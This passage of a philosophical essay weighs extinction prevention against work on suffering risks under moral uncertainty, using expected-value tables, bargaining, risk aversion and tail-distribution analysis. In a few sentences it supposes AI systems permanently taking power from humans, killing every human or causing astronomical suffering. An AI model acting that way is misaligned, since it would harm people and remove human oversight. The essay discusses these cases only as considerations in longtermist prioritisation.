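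| Project | Classical utilitarianism (90%) | Suffering-focused view (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the suffering-focused *w* is 200** | | | |
| Extinction project | 0.99 | −1 | 0.79 |
| S-risk project | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| **If the suffering-focused *w* is 1,000** | | | |
| Extinction project | 0.99 | −9 | −0.01 |
| S-risk project | 0.002 | 2 | 0.20 |

The last column weights each view's figure by the altruist's credence in that view. Adding values across views requires a common scale, and the scale used here gives a unit of happiness the same value on both views.

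With *w* = 200, the extinction project is worth about 19 times as much as the s-risk project, although it does harm on one of the two views. With *w* = 1,000, the s-risk project is worth more. It takes the lead when *w* passes about 824, while the extinction project is still good in expectation. At *w* = 900, for example, the expected values are 0.09 for the extinction project and 0.18 for the s-risk project. The calculation adds nothing for being good on both views, so the s-risk project ranks first only when its expected value is larger.

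Anyone who thinks that agreement between views should count for something in itself therefore needs a different principle.

### Ruling out what some view condemns

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every credible view and better on at least one. Hardly anyone would choose a dominated option. The s-risk project dominates doing nothing, but it does not dominate the extinction project, because a classical utilitarian prefers the extinction project (0.99 versus 0.002). Dominance therefore does not settle which of the two projects to choose.

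A stricter rule would allow only options that no credible view counts as worse than doing nothing. This gives the s-risk project the priority that the premise needs, whether *w* is 200 or 1,000. But the rule would exclude the extinction project even if it were a million times larger and only one credible view counted it as slightly harmful. The result therefore depends heavily on which views count as credible. If the average view does, the rule can exclude some s-risk work too, because that view sometimes favours adding miserable lives.

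The rule gives a different result if "condemn" means "judge to be wrong". On a utilitarian view that requires people to do the most good they can, choosing the s-risk project is wrong if the extinction project would do more good. In the example, there is a 90% chance that only the extinction project is permissible.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible ignores how much is at stake on each view. In their example, Kira must order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has some credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, some in two views on which animals matter too (though one of them doesn't count clams), and some in an absolute ban on pork. The linguine has the best chance of being permissible, at 50%. Yet the curry seems wiser, because at worst it means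 a less enjoyable dinner, while the other dishes might involve a serious wrong.

The curry resembles a sign-robust option, and it is appealing because it is only slightly worse than the best option on the views that favor something else. But a classical utilitarian who chooses the s-risk project over the extinction project gives up 99.8% of the good they could have done.

### Refusing to act when the sign is in doubt

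Putting a figure like 10% on a suffering weight may seem arbitrary. An alternative is to treat every weight from 1 to 1,000 as credible, and count an action as good only if it is good at all of them. The s-risk project passes this test, but the extinction project does not. DiGiovanni makes a similar complaint, that preventing extinction is not robustly positive.

Failing to be good on every view does not make the extinction project worse than the s-risk project. The extinction project is better at weights below about 83 and worse at weights above that, so it is also uncertain which project is better. Someone who rejects an option only when some other option is better at every credible weight will reject doing nothing, but may choose either project.

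To favour the s-risk project, this person must also hold that a sure improvement takes precedence over an uncertain one. That gives "doing nothing" a special status it may not deserve. Greaves and Ord point out that inaction is itself an action in the relevant sense. For a foundation that already runs the extinction project, closing it is worth 0.01(*w* − 100), and the sign of this value is just as uncertain as the sign of the value of opening it. Under the same rule, whether a foundation should run the project would therefore depend on whether it already does.

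The result also depends on how one groups actions. Combine the extinction project with five s-risk projects, and the total is

0.01(100 − *w*) + 5 × 0.002*w* = 1

at every suffering weight. Together the six projects are sign-robust, though one of them fails the test alone. People who work to prevent extinction could take this as practical advice, since enough s-risk work alongside their own would make the combination good at every weight. It is no reason to stop preventing extinction.

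### Bargaining between views

Althaus and Gloor, in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, appeal to a moral parliament, an idea Newberry and Ord trace to a suggestion by Bostrom in 2006. As Newberry and Ord describe it, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, propose compromises, trade votes across issues, and then vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour a voting system in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, which prevents a majority from ignoring everyone else.

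In the example with *w* = 1,000, there are 90 classical utilitarian delegates and 10 suffering-focused ones. If they don't reach a deal, there is a 90% chance of the extinction project and a 10% chance of the s-risk project. The classical utilitarians value this lottery at 0.89 and the suffering-focused delegates value it at −7.9. The classical utilitarians will not agree to the s-risk project, even though it is good on both views, because it is worth only 0.002 to them.

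But suppose someone proposes adding safeguards to the project to prevent extinction, making it 5% less effective at preventing extinction but removing 0.002 units of suffering. The safer project is worth 0.94 to the classical utilitarians and −6.55 to the suffering-focused delegates. Both groups prefer it to the lottery, so both should vote for it. Under simple majority rule, the classical utilitarians would not need a deal and would choose the project without safeguards.

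A sign-robust option does much better when the views would otherwise lead to opposing actions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who is giving away her savings and is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that bringing people into existence is wrong. A fertility charity would lead to two more births and a contraception charity to two fewer, so if Jane splits the money between them, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets do some good on both views, though they aren't the best option on either. Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should spend everything on the nets.

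Groups that campaign for and against space settlement are in a similar position, and work to prevent s-risks could serve them as malaria nets serve Jane. But the case depends on an even balance between the opposing views. If Jane had 90% credence in total utilitarianism and divided her money accordingly, the fertility charity would get nine times as much as the contraception charity. After the two donations partly offset each other, four-fifths of her savings would still have an effect that total utilitarians welcome, so they would have much less reason to compromise.

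Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale because each delegate compares options only by the standards of one view. It supports Althaus and Gloor's conclusion that s-risks should get significant resources, but mostly because suffering-focused views have a good share of the votes. The other delegates' agreement that preventing s-risks is good reduces the concessions needed for a deal. That agreement matters most for safeguards and other additions that require little sacrifice from the majority, and less for a choice between whole projects.

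### High stakes and large populations

When someone who is unsure about population ethics maximises expected value, the total view has more influence on their choice as the population grows, because its stakes keep growing with the number of people affected. On the average view and most person-affecting views, the stakes stay the same or approach a limit.

Greaves and Ord illustrate this with a sacrifice to prevent extinction. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and the present generation could lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. The sacrifice is then 99 times as good on the total view as it is bad on a person-affecting view. Someone who thinks the person-affecting view is 50 times as likely to be true as the total view should still make the sacrifice.

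This helps the argument about s-risks by reducing the importance of views that are indifferent to preventing future misery or even oppose it, such as the person-affecting view without the asymmetry and the average view. But for the same reason, it also makes preventing extinction more important.

Scale alone cannot settle the disagreement between a classical utilitarian and someone with a high *w*. If the future were a million times larger, with the same proportions of happiness and suffering, every value in the table of the two projects would be a million times larger and the order would not change. Greaves and Ord note that a view can avoid being outweighed by the total view only if the loss it assigns to the total view's preferred option grows without limit as the population grows. They doubt that any serious candidate meets this condition, apart from views with a critical level. They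 do not list a total view with a high suffering weight, which would meet it because a larger future would usually contain more suffering.

When someone divides their credence between such views, their choice should depend on the credence-weighted average of the weights. Greaves and Ord show that 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level *α* have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with critical level *α*/5. Suffering weights combine in a similar way. Someone with 90% credence in *w* = 1 and 10% in *w* = 1,000 should act as if certain that *w* = 100.9, and the s-risk project is the better choice whenever this average is above about 83.

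Unfortunately, very unlikely views can have a huge effect on an average. A credence of one in 10,000 in *w* = 1,000,000 raises the average to about 101, as much as the 10% credence in *w* = 1,000 did. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, *w* is in effect infinite, and any credence above zero in this view seems to determine the answer.

Greaves and Ord agree that expected value goes wrong in some cases of this kind. A minute credence that it is very good to set cats on fire should not guide anyone's behaviour. But it is sensible to insure a house even if the chance of making a claim is well under 1%. They put the total view in the same category as insurance, since an honest enquirer should probably give it at least 1% credence. Suffering-focused views belong in that category too if they deserve close to 10%. The argument is much weaker if it needs a one-in-a-million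 chance of an enormous *w*.

The choice of scale can matter even more than the credences. In the table, happiness is equally valuable on both views, and suffering is 1,000 times worse on the suffering-focused view. One could just as well assume that suffering is equally bad on both views and that happiness is worth a thousandth as much on the suffering-focused one. The extinction project is then worth −0.009 on the suffering-focused view, and the s-risk project is worth 0.002. The extinction project's overall expected value becomes 0.89, far higher than the s-risk project's 0.002.

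According to Greaves and Ord, one way to find a common scale is to start from something two theories agree about. Happiness and suffering are both candidates here, but they give opposite results. Other methods try to give each theory equal influence, which may remove the total view's advantage in large populations. An altruist who relies on expected value to favour s-risk work should therefore be able to explain why happiness is the right thing to hold fixed.

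### Giving more weight to the worst case

Many people would rather have 30 units of something good for certain than a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of nothing, although the gamble is worth 50 on average. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits this preference. It gives more weight to worse outcomes and less to better ones, by an amount that depends on the person's attitude to risk. A common way to represent an aversion to risk is to square the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The 50% chance of 100 units then gets a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, so the gamble is worth 25, which is less than the certain 30.

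A cautious person could treat moral uncertainty in the same way. In the example, the average future is worth 99 if classical utilitarianism is true and −900 if suffering counts 1,000 times as much, so the suffering-focused view is the bad case. Squaring the 0.9 weight on classical utilitarianism lowers it to 0.81 and raises the weight on the suffering-focused view from 0.1 to 0.19. Because the s-risk project is worth more if suffering matters more, it now overtakes the extinction project once the suffering-focused *w* passes about 434, instead of 824.

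But this kind of caution favors whatever helps most in the bad case, whether or not it is good on every view. With *w* = 1,000, the s-risk project has a risk-weighted value of 0.38, while a project that *raised* the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have a value of 0.91. The calculation leaves out the people who would die and every duty not to kill them, but it shows that risk aversion does not reliably favor sign-robust options.

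Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches a similar result without any moral uncertainty. In this paper, which the philosophy journal *The Monist* published in 2024, a donor counts happiness and suffering equally and considers four possible futures:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people live in bliss for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
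| A middling future | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Ten billion people live in misery for a billion years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that painlessly raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures adjust in proportion. Giving to the Fund raises expected value by about a billion units, while giving to the Foundation lowers it by about a billion.

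Squaring lowers the weight on the blissful future to one in 10 billion and raises the weight on the miserable future to about one in 5 million. Misery now counts 2,000 times as heavily as bliss, instead of a hundredth as much, and the Foundation comes out best. Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving to the Foundation, though. Many readers will instead conclude that one of the assumptions behind the result is false, and Pettigrew remains agnostic about which conclusion to draw.

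The result is a warning to anyone who wants to support s-risk work by giving bad outcomes extra weight. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew in the same issue of the journal, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) first question why morality should require so much caution. Pettigrew's broadest argument is that a decision should reflect the attitudes to risk of everyone it affects, with more weight for the cautious. For example, a lead hiker in bad weather cannot consult the others on the rope but knows that a few of them would want to turn back. Most people think the leader should turn back.

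Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this more naturally. Such a duty would also explain why it is fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of cash without asking how they feel about risk. Knutsson's objection to gambling with other people's suffering similarly appeals to consent, so it doesn't need Pettigrew's decision theory.

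Respecting everyone's attitude to risk becomes even harder when a decision affects who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent choosing between a quiet suburb and a hectic city. Great happiness and great misery are equally probable for the child in both places, but the suburb is slightly more pleasant. The child would grow up cautious in the suburb but fond of risk in the city. If the parent judges each option by the attitude of the child who would result, the city seems better, because a city child would think the gamble worthwhile. This is odd, since every possible outcome is slightly worse there. More generally, Mogensen (2022) says in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* that nobody knows an acceptable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when the population depends on the choice.

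Pettigrew also considers a simpler view, on which each person applies their own attitude to risk. Someone may be cautious by temperament, so these objections do not settle the matter. But caution about risk is a poor substitute for concern about suffering, as another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's cases shows. There is a 70% chance that civilisations on two planets both become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. With squaring, neither gamble is worth taking, so a cautious humanity would choose to die out. It can die out now, or first wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation from arising there. There is a 50% chance that it can.

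Dying out now has a risk-weighted value of −2 and waiting has one of −15.5, so a risk-averse person would choose to die out now and leave the other planet to a gamble they consider unacceptable. This happens because waiting adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness gets the more sensible ranking, with −20 for dying out now and −10 for waiting. Giving suffering extra weight and being averse to risk can both make a person fear bad futures, but they can lead to opposite choices.

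Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most useful reply is that giving to the Quiet End Foundation is a bad way to prevent misery, even for the most cautious donor. Hardly anyone expects all of humanity to agree to die out, and the realistic means of extinction, such as war or engineered disease, could leave survivors in a worse world. A donor can instead work directly on the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the probability of misery by making a middling or happy future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely.

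In Pettigrew's model, the direct approach also has to achieve very little to match the Foundation. The Foundation raises the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, but nearly all of that probability comes from the middling future, and the probability of the miserable future falls by only about one in a trillion. With squaring, a donor could do as much good as the Foundation by moving about one in a trillion of probability from the miserable future to the middling one, without making extinction more likely.

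## Keeping options open and improving the future as rival common ground

People with different moral views might agree on long-term goals besides preventing s-risks. One is to keep humanity alive, so that later generations can work out what is right and act on it. Another is to improve the futures in which we survive, including those that would have been fairly good anyway. If either goal has as much support across moral views as preventing s-risks does, moral uncertainty gives no special reason to prefer preventing s-risks to that goal.

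### Survival and option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. According to DiGiovanni, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that preserving it is the most robust way to improve the long-term future under moral uncertainty, and that this means giving priority to preventing extinction. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Our present moral views may be badly mistaken.
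2. If humanity survives, people can reflect on morality at length and will probably improve their views.
3. They will be able and willing to act on what they learn.
4. Extinction would end this process for good.

Even someone who now thinks s-risks matter most should therefore put humanity's survival first for a while. Humanity may discover a better moral view, and the gain in that case may exceed the loss if their present view is right.

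Suppose that survival leads with equal probability to a good future worth 100 or a bad one worth −120, and that extinction leaves an empty universe worth 0. Survival is then worth −10 on average. But suppose that people heading for the bad future have a chance *c* of noticing and changing course, which would bring its value up to 0. Survival is now worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × (1 − *c*) × 120 = 60*c* − 10,

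which is positive if *c* is above one in six. With *c* = 0.5, it is worth 20.

But *c* is the chance of changing course in futures that would otherwise be bad, and DiGiovanni replies that s-risks tend to occur in futures where ordinary human values have lost control. Suppose that careful reflection guides events in 95% of the good futures and 5% of the bad ones. It then guides half of all futures, but *c* is only 0.05, and survival is worth −7. Someone who gives more weight to suffering needs a higher *c*. If they value the bad future at −1,000, they should welcome survival only if *c* is above 0.9.

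DiGiovanni describes two ways humanity could lose control without going extinct. If people settle space before they have reflected enough, the distances between their civilisations may make it very hard to coordinate on preventing s-risks or on any other moral priority. If AI systems permanently take power from humans, they may cause s-risks, and human reflection will no longer matter much.

The third step can also fail while humans remain in charge. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and a co-author, points out that a dictator could discover what is morally valuable and not care, or could refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. People might even make binding commitments that prevent them from changing their plans later.

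Humans must therefore survive to be able to reflect and change course, but survival is not enough. Anyone who cares about option value should also want to prevent permanent dictatorship, premature space settlement and other forms of lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and international agreements that slow AI development to allow more time for deliberation. These measures keep options open even if they do nothing to prevent extinction.

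### Existential risk as a common cause

*Existential risk as common cause* (Leech, 2018) suggests that someone who thinks only art makes life worth living should worry about human extinction as well as arts funding, because art needs people to enjoy it. The same reasoning applies to friendship, knowledge, justice and most of the more than 100 values listed by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. To make preventing extinction the *most important* goal for all these people, Leech adds two conditions: extinction has to be fairly likely fairly soon, and people have to be able to do something about it.

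Leech lists many exceptions. Some are people whose views give them no duty to do as much good as possible for the world at large, such as egoists, nihilists and those who put their own community first. Others believe in "honouring" values instead of promoting them. For example, someone can honour honesty by never lying, without trying to make the world more honest. Most of these people could excuse themselves from s-risk work on the same grounds.

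The more relevant exceptions are people who think life is bad overall, people who expect humanity to do more harm than good, and people who consider s-risks worse than the end of the world. Leech concedes that even an ordinary utilitarian could join them if space colonisation or simulations were bound to multiply the number of suffering beings. Leech calls work on s-risks "admirable and important", but thinks the case for it depends more on one's values.

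In the discussion below the essay, a reader pointed out that the argument also works in reverse, since extinction would end cruelty, injustice and pain, and people may agree more about these evils than about what is good. Leech doubted that many people make avoiding these evils their primary value. The reader replied that the question is then how much weight the evils get, which brings back the suffering weight *w*. Preventing extinction can still be good or bad depending on *w*, whereas a well-targeted cure for astronomical suffering is good for any value of *w*.

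Leech once thought the argument was stronger for people who are unsure which values are right, but no longer believes this follows. Such people may also be unsure whether morality requires anyone to maximise anything, and a longer list of values does not resolve that uncertainty.

### Is the future either near-best or near-worthless?

DiGiovanni notes that moral uncertainty arguably favours making future experiences better over making more of them. But the usual advice, at least for people who care equally about all generations, has been to focus on avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for this, called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

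*Beyond Existential Risk* tests maxipok with an imaginary world government. Small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future permanently 5% less valuable. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it, yet maxipok favors the government because it lowers the risk of extinction.

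More generally, let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do. If an action changes these to *P*′ and *K*′, its value is

(*P*′ − *P*)*K* + *P*′(*K*′ − *K*).

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of improving futures without a catastrophe. For the world government, the terms are +1 and −5.

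Maxipok would still be good advice if the second term were always tiny, as it would be if futures divided sharply into near-best and near-worthless ones and nothing we did could produce anything in between. MacAskill and his co-author call this claim Dichotomy and examine three reasons for believing it.

One possibility is that every reasonably good civilisation eventually becomes nearly ideal. Wealth could help, because people soon run out of ways to benefit from spending on themselves. If they care even slightly about morality, they may devote most of a vast fortune to it. But they may have the wrong morality and spend the fortune on endless temples to a favoured god. Others may have selfish desires that are never satisfied, such as a collector's desire to own ever more stars.

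Perhaps value instead has an upper limit that a merely very good future would nearly reach. A hundred billion people living wonderful lives in and around the solar system does seem nearly as good as a future needs to be. But MacAskill and his co-author, like Parfit, see no such limit on how bad suffering can get. With an upper limit and no lower one, bad futures could range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad, so Dichotomy fails. Humanity's survival might also be bad in expectation. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future could be over 10^22 times as bad as the wonderful one is good. On these assumptions, even a one-in-10^22 chance of it would outweigh everything good. MacAskill and his co-author treat this as a reason not to defend Maxipok by appealing to an upper limit.

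The third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so that a civilisation either finds it or achieves almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, but pleasant feelings may grow only logarithmically with whatever causes them. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on the claim but denies that it would establish Dichotomy, because different groups could divide up space. The future could then have any fraction of its possible value, depending on how much went to those who used it best.

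The other general objection is based on uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks two forecasts are equally likely to be right. In the first, the future is worth either 0 or 100, and in the second, every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Together, the forecasts give a 50% chance that the future's value will fall strictly between 0 and 100, where modest improvements count.

This would not matter if the best future were worth a million on the first forecast, because everything up to 100 would then be nearly worthless in comparison. MacAskill and his co-author see no good reason to expect such a difference if Dichotomy rests on convergence or on an upper limit. If it rests on the extreme value of the best uses, some methods of comparing moral theories do produce such a difference, but those methods lead to a runaway calculation. A theory on which the best uses are 100,000 times better than ordinary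 ones outweighs a theory on which they are 1,000 times better, unless the first is at least 100 times less likely. A theory on which they are ten billion times better outweighs that one in turn, and the expected value grows without limit.

### The 2025 debate

The EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, held Existential Choices Debate Week on 17–23 March 2025. Readers rated how far they agreed that work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" is better than work on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The statement applied only "on the margin", meaning to additional work rather than all work.

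"Our" referred to intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held that week, MacAskill warned that this definition would confuse people. If an AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation, that would not count as "our" extinction. Most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future rather than preventing extinction.

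The definition partly explains why participants' estimates of the risk varied so much. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, because some AI would probably outlast almost any catastrophe that AI caused. MacAskill guessed 1–5% for events that would eventually lead to the end of intelligent life on Earth. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, estimated the risk at about 90% without an enforced moratorium. He expected AI to destroy the biosphere and did not think AI successors would count as life or matter morally.

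MacAskill favoured improving the future, mainly because so few people work on it. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut by a tenth of a percentage point the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill did not expect anyone to spend that much, though he thought demand for preventing extinction would grow as the dangers became clearer. But he thought hardly anyone would pay to ensure that distant stars were put to good use. Other participants replied that officials had designed the $10 million figure for much smaller decisions.

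The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction lasts forever, but improvements to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century considerably more likely than extinction, because AI systems could enforce a set of laws indefinitely and whoever first settled a star system could probably defend it. Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in.

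Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, supported improving the future for a different reason. St Jules sees no benefit in creating happy people for their own sake. On this view, preventing extinction mainly helps the billions already alive, while improving the future could help astronomically many. MacAskill raised the usual difficulty for person-affecting views, that our actions change who will exist. St Jules replied that some person-affecting views avoid this problem. On these views, it is better for a happier person to exist instead of a less happy one, even if it is not better for someone to exist than no one.

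The forum user jackva thought the exercise might be counterproductive, because few projects clearly belong on only one side of the question, and a public debate about weighing extinction prevention against other goals could alienate people who would otherwise help.

### Better good futures and less terrible bad ones

MacAskill proposed replacing the two sides of the debate with four kinds of work. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how each relates to s-risks.

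| Kind of work | Example | Does it reduce s-risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring that there is a future at all | Preventing a pandemic that kills everyone | Only if it prevents something worse, such as a crueller successor |
| Making human-controlled futures better | Legal protection for digital minds | Often, but not if it only makes a good future better |
| Making AI-controlled futures better | Making misaligned AI less malicious | Usually |
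| Making human control more likely | Preventing AI takeover | Only if humans would cause less suffering than AI |

The overlap is greatest where the same decision could lead to either a very good or a very bad future. Sharing power widely before anyone builds an AI that could entrench a ruler makes a flourishing society more likely and a sadistic dictatorship less likely. In Tremlett's symposium, another participant, OscarD, found it surprisingly hard to think of important work that people would rank differently depending on whether they focused on preventing extinction or improving the future, since a wiser transition to advanced AI would help with both. The exceptions included research on digital minds, which ranks higher if the aim is to improve the future, and asteroid defence, which ranks lower.

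The two aims separate when one looks at the value of catastrophes themselves. The formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* treats every existential catastrophe as worth zero, so an empty universe counts the same as one full of torment. To tell them apart, let *L* be the average value of the future after a catastrophe. An action's value is then

(*P*′ − *P*)(*K* − *L*) + *P*′(*K*′ − *K*) + (1 − *P*′)(*L*′ − *L*).

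Much worst-case work belongs in the third term, including efforts to make a misaligned AI less cruel. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leads to 10 units of suffering and no happiness, and that all other futures contain 100 units of happiness and no suffering. One project raises happiness in the good futures by 1%, which is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 whatever the suffering weight *w*. Another reduces suffering after a catastrophe by a fifth, which is worth 0.1 × 2*w* = 0.2*w*. The second project is better if *w* is above 4.5.

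Both projects are good at every suffering weight, so sign-robustness does not favour worst-case work over improving good futures. Only someone who gives happiness no value would be indifferent to the first project. However, a small amount of added suffering could outweigh its benefits. If each extra unit of happiness came with 0.01 units of suffering, perhaps because a larger economy used more digital workers, the project would be harmful on any view with *w* above 100.

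Improving the future also raises the question of whose idea of improvement should prevail. In the symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, described such efforts, with deliberate cynicism, as "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, for instance, giving better moral outlooks slightly more representation when people divide up space. A believer who wants temples and a utilitarian who wants blissful minds would both support this in principle, but each would expect the other to lose territory. They could agree much more easily that nobody should use their territory for torture.

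John nevertheless gave s-risks low priority, expecting suffering to be a very small part of how our descendants use their resources. But John was less sure about the extremes, because a universe devoted to maximum pleasure seemed unexciting, while one devoted to maximum suffering seemed awful.

The forum planned a related debate for 23–29 March 2026 on whether a world in which AI goes well for humans will by default go well for other sentient beings too (Tremlett, 2026, *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*). If so, people who want a good human future are already doing much of what is needed to prevent s-risks, but otherwise they could get that future and still leave animals and digital minds to suffer.

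## How much future suffering lies in the worst outcomes

Someone who wants to reduce suffering can try to improve ordinary futures or avert terrible ones. In Gloor's 2018 comparison of the two, people stay on Earth in 10% of futures, and life goes on as it does now, with poverty, disease, factory farms and starving wild animals. In another 10%, a civilisation spreads through space and fills it with astronomically many beings who have little or no happiness. Nine in ten of them suffer moderately and the rest suffer severely. One project would turn every Earth-bound future into a paradise without suffering. Another would lower the chance of the terrible future from 10% to 9% and raise the chance of an Earth-bound one from 10% to 11%.

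Gloor concludes that the second project prevents vastly more suffering. Suppose the Earth-bound future contains one unit of suffering and the terrible one contains a million. Creating paradise removes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units on average, while the second project removes 0.01 × 999,999, or about 10,000. The second project would come out ahead even if the terrible future were only 12 times as bad as the Earth-bound one. (A classical utilitarian would also count the happiness in the paradise, which the comparison ignores.)

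DiGiovanni adds a reason to leave ordinary suffering to later generations. If no s-risk occurs, they may end most of the severe suffering even without special effort now, since health and life satisfaction have been improving and cultivated meat could replace farmed animals. Digital minds may also take fewer resources to create than biological ones and be easier to design for happiness. Lock-in, by contrast, would leave later generations unable to help. DiGiovanni is less sure that anyone will help wild animals unless people argue for it now.

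Gloor's example assumes that the terrible future has a 10% chance. If the chance were below one in ten million, preventing that future altogether would remove less suffering than creating paradise. The argument for prioritizing the worst futures therefore depends on how quickly futures become less likely as they get worse.

### Measuring the tail

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann ranks all possible futures by how much suffering they contain and defines the worst 1% as the worst futures with a combined probability of 1%. Their share of expected suffering is *S*(1%)/*S*(100%), where *S*(1%) is the amount they contribute and *S*(100%) is the total. Under Baumann's extreme outcome dominance hypothesis, this share is large. Any cutoff for "large" is arbitrary, but Baumann suggests more than 50% for the worst 1% of futures, or more than 80% for the worst 5%.

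Another measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a few futures contain nearly all of it. Baumann suggests 0.75 as a cutoff. The Gini coefficient for global income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

Calculating any of these numbers requires a probability distribution for the amount of future suffering. Baumann finds it plausible that this amount is a product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. The logarithm of suffering is then a sum of many independent quantities, which tends towards a bell curve, so suffering itself follows a log-normal distribution. Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of suffering.

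The share in the worst 1% takes three steps to work out:

1. On a bell curve, the top 1% begins 2.326 standard deviations above the middle.
2. Weighting each future by its suffering moves the whole curve up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape.
3. The same starting point is now only 2.326 − σ standard deviations above the middle, so the share beyond it is Φ(σ − 2.326), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

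For σ = 2, this is Φ(−0.326), or about 37%. For the worst 5%, 1.645 replaces 2.326. The Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function. Baumann gives the coefficient for σ = 1 and σ = 2.

| σ | Where the worst 1% begins, compared with the median future | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% | Share in the worst 5% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much suffering | 9% | 26% | 0.52 |
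| 2 | 105 times | 37% | 64% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1,070 times | 75% | 91% | 0.97 |

The hypothesis fails on all three measures when σ = 1 and passes on all three when σ = 3. When σ = 2, it passes on the Gini coefficient but fails on both shares.

Nobody knows σ. Baumann is not sure that expected suffering varies by more than a factor of about a million between possible states of the world. If that range covers 99.7% of the probability, σ is about 2.3 and the worst 1% holds about half of expected suffering. If it covers only 95%, σ is about 3.5 and the share rises to 88%. Whether worst cases dominate can therefore depend on a small difference in how one interprets a rough guess.

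The share of suffering in the worst outcomes also depends on the shape of the distribution. Under a normal distribution, extreme outcomes do not dominate. A Pareto distribution, which often describes wealth, can have a heavier tail than a log-normal one. Its index sets how quickly the tail thins out. With an index of 1.1, its Gini coefficient is 0.83, almost the same as for the log-normal distribution with σ = 2, but its worst 1% of outcomes hold 66% of the total suffering, compared with 37% for the log-normal.

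Baumann also warns against counting uncertainty that has no bearing on what to do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe has room for 1,000 times as many beings as people think, whatever anyone does. Those futures would contain about 91% of expected suffering, but knowing this would not help anyone choose a project. Baumann therefore prefers to compare the expected suffering in different states that civilisation might settle into, defined by features such as who holds power and how well they cooperate.

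### Wars, disasters and crime

Because no one can observe future suffering, Baumann looks at how other bad things vary in severity. The evidence is strongest for wars, whose death tolls seem to follow a Pareto distribution. Baumann finds it at least plausible, though not completely obvious, that people should concentrate on preventing the worst wars. Gloor points out that under such a distribution, a few rare events can account for most of the harm, so the absence of a third world war so far is not very reassuring.

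Damage from natural disasters also has a heavy tail, and it seems right to prepare mainly for severe ones. Yet hardly anyone prepares for an earthquake that kills half the world's population. Similarly, police forces spend a significant part of their budgets, but not all of it, on the worst crimes, even though murder is far worse than theft.

There are reasons to expect future suffering to be more concentrated than this. Most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with what is physically possible, so the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse. But the harm from wars and crimes also spans many orders of magnitude. Researchers have described specific ways extreme suffering could occur, such as threats between powerful agents, but people can also describe specific ways a third world war could start. Factory farming is usually proposed as the dominant source of the suffering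 humans cause today, but industrial fishing and insect farming may rival it.

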